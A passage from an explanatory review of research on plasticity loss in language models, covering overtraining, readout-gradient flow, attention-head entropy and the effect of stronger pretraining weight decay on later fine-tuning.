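The third measure concerned attention heads, the parts of a transformer that decide which earlier tokens to use. The researchers call a head lazy if it spreads its attention almost evenly over thousands of tokens, because it can then do little more than average them. A collapsed head concentrates on very few tokens. Entropy is highest when attention is even, so they classified heads as lazy if their average entropy was above 90% of the maximum and as collapsed if it was below 10%. Whole layers sometimes became lazy or collapsed,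 but the pattern again differed between models. Lazy heads multiplied before the decline in the 106-million model and after it in the 12-million model.

This agrees with the earlier finding of Lyle and others that no single quantity explains every case of lost plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest remedies including stronger weight decay, selective weight re-initialisation, and shrink and perturb, but they tested none of them.

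### Overtrained models

Longer pretraining can also make a model more fragile. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. The model kept improving during pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the version that had seen 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one that had seen 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. On those tests, it was no better than a version with half as much pretraining. When they instead taught OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining did not harm the new skill, but the model forgot more of its old ones. They found no such harm in a model with 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

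The saved versions all came from one training run with a falling learning rate, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of text they had seen. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions of ordinary web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had trained longer.

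Their analysis of a simple linear network helps to explain why. The network learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the loss by s², but later noise can damage that feature, which raises the expected loss by cs, where c depends on the amount of noise. If c is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds only 1 to the expected damage. Learning a feature of strength 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.04 but adds 0.1 to the expected damage. Once the remaining features are weaker than c, more pretraining still lowers the loss before the noise but raises the expected loss after it.

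Overtraining resembles plasticity loss in that more training on one kind of data leads to worse results on the next, even with no penalty involved. But in overtraining the weights still move, and their movement does more damage than it would have earlier in training, so much of the harm is forgetting. Raising the learning rate, which restored plasticity in some image and Atari experiments, would probably make the forgetting worse. Lowering it protects old skills but can leave the model unable to learn the new one properly.

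In the linear network, pulling the weights towards their pretrained values, as a consolidation penalty does, delayed the damage but had the same drawback. Even with the learning rate tuned for the new task, longer pretraining eventually worsened the small models' results on that task for two of six fine-tuning datasets. It also worsened their predictions of web text after fine-tuning on four of the six.

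Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that their formula is consistent with these findings, since it predicts that the decline starts at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model the size of OLMo-1B and far beyond 3 trillion for one with 7 billion weights. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because the two studies measured different things.

### Errors that no longer reach the lower layers

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, trace both forgetting and plasticity loss to how an error on one token changes the rest of the model. A language model's last layer, the readout, turns the network's features into a score for every vocabulary token. The error also has one entry per token, which is 1 minus the predicted probability for the correct token and the negative of the predicted probability for every other token. An update that corrects this error also changes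 the model's other predictions, and the model forgets if correct old answers become less likely. Over time, the updates also change the readout, through which all later errors pass to reach the lower layers.

One of two kinds of forgetting is a collision, in which a few updates strongly contradict the model's confident predictions. If the model gives 90% to "Paris" and 1% to "Lyon", and the training text has "Lyon", the squared error is about 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. Skipping updates with squared errors above 1.5 or 1.8 reduced this kind of forgetting and changed accuracy on a school mathematics test by at most 2.6 percentage points.

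In erosion, many small conflicts add up, and skipping the largest errors helps much less. After fine-tuning on worked mathematics solutions, a model with 4 billion weights failed to answer with just a letter on 63.7% of multiple-choice questions that asked for one, up from 11.4%. Its accuracy hardly changed, so it had mostly lost the answer format rather than the knowledge. Labelling the mathematics examples "Problem" and "Result" instead of "Question" and "Answer" reduced the failure rate to 31.5% without harming mathematics performance.

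For plasticity, Ren and colleagues measure how much of an error gets through the readout. If W is the readout matrix and g is the error, they average

|Wᵀg|² / |g|²

over the tokens of a task. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, with readout rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The error is (0.5, −0.5), the signal passed down is also (0.5, −0.5), and the ratio is 1. If training on something else changes the second row to (0.8, 0.6), the same error sends down only (0.1, −0.3), and the ratio falls to 0.2. If the rows became identical, the lower layers would receive no signal for telling the two tokens apart, however wrong the model was. This is a further way for weights to lose their useful gradient, and it can happen even if no unit is dormant.

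They tested the idea by training models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights on about 100 million tokens of biomedical text, then fine-tuning saved versions on mathematics, programming and general questions. As the biomedical training went on, the ratio fell for all three tasks and later versions learned them more slowly, but neither happened for biomedical text itself.

The researchers then reset the readout before fine-tuning, restoring its values from before the biomedical training rather than using random weights. This recovered part of the lost learning speed, and restoring the last four transformer layers as well usually recovered a little more. The reset helped more when the ratio had fallen further, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across models, tasks and saved versions.

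The correlation is good evidence that the readout matters. But the original readout had learned from a lot of general text, so restoring it may have brought back useful knowledge as well as the ability to learn. A comparison with a random readout would help separate the two effects. The reset also discards whatever the readout learned from the biomedical text. Ren and colleagues present it as a test of their explanation rather than a method for deployed models.

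Short sequences of fine-tuning caused much less plasticity loss. The researchers trained a model with 0.5 billion weights on mathematics, programming and general questions in turn, with 20 passes through each dataset, more than usual. The readout shifted towards the current task, but later tasks became only slightly harder to fit, and the effect was hard to see in the training loss.

### Stronger weight decay during pretraining

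The simplest remedy tested on larger models is to increase weight decay during pretraining above the usual 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.0002, a weight that received no gradient for 10,000 steps would keep about 82% of its value with weight decay of 0.1, but only about 14% with weight decay of 1.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with different settings and then fine-tuned them. The last column gives the setting with the best average result on six reasoning tasks:

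| Model | Tokens per weight | Best weight decay for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the pretraining weight decay that produced the best fine-tuned model was higher than the one that produced the lowest pretraining loss. In the last case, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 slightly worsened the pretraining loss, from 2.609 to 2.621, but noticeably improved the fine-tuned model. Choosing the model with the lowest pretraining loss would therefore have led to worse results after fine-tuning. The benefit of stronger decay persisted when the researchers varied the learning rate, batch size and weight decay used in fine-tuning.

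Plasticity here means performance after fine-tuning, which also depends on how good the model was before it. Models trained with stronger weight decay had features from which a simple linear classifier could more easily read the topic or mood of a text, so they may have had less left to learn. They also fitted their training text less closely, and some of their attention matrices had about half the usual rank. Low rank is often a sign of lost plasticity, but here it accompanied better learning, as it did for shrink and perturb on permuted MNIST. These measurements don't show which change was responsible for the better learning.

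Stronger weight decay has drawbacks. In some cases, the models that learned new tasks best also lost more of their earlier performance during fine-tuning. In the model trained on 140 tokens per weight, a weight decay of 1 lowered accuracy on general language tests from 61% to 56% before any fine-tuning. The best setting fell as pretraining grew longer, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that a lower pretraining loss may matter more than plasticity in very large models with long training runs. Ren and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 barely changed how much of an error the readout passed down. They tested nothing above 0.1, the usual setting, so their result doesn't rule out a benefit from higher values.

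### Protecting old skills as well

Weight decay does nothing to preserve a particular old task. Cho and colleagues tried to maintain both stability and plasticity in a Llama model with more than a billion weights by combining Weight Space Consolidation with replay. Their method needs memory for only two copies of the model, whereas merging methods that combine separately stored models need one copy for each task, or eight in their test.

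The language experiment by Cho and colleagues is weak evidence about plasticity, because they measured plasticity directly only in small image classifiers. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues add that eight tasks may be too few for plasticity loss to appear. In their own experiments, even the model with 27 million weights was still improving after eight. The benefit Cho and colleagues found could therefore have come from better retention or from averaging the weights, rather than from restored plasticity. The evidence for penalties on low-rank adapters has the same gap, since those tests also covered short sequences of tasks.

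### Whether it is a practical problem yet

The strongest reason for concern is that developers now pretrain small models for a very long time. Springer and colleagues note that Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula from the multilingual study predicts that the decline for a model of that size starts at about 10 trillion. If the formula holds, some widely used models have already been pretrained past the point where they are best suited to further training. The biomedical experiments suggest that training on a narrow subject can slow later learning after only 100 million tokens.

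However, the measured losses were mostly a few percent or less, and in the multilingual study they appeared later in larger models. A model that has lost some plasticity may still learn far faster than one with random weights. Developers can also avoid a long chain of updates by starting each round of fine-tuning from the original pretrained model. They lose whatever the later versions learned, unless they kept the data to retrain on, but they also undo any damage from those updates.

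Plasticity loss is therefore probably a minor problem for a large model that goes through pretraining and a few rounds of fine-tuning, but it could become serious for a model that developers update in place for years. None of these experiments tests that case at the size of the leading models. The longest sequence of tasks used models with at most 314 million weights, and even the September 2026 work on the readout used models with at most 3 billion in its plasticity tests. A developer could check a larger model by giving the same probe task to versions saved at intervals during training.
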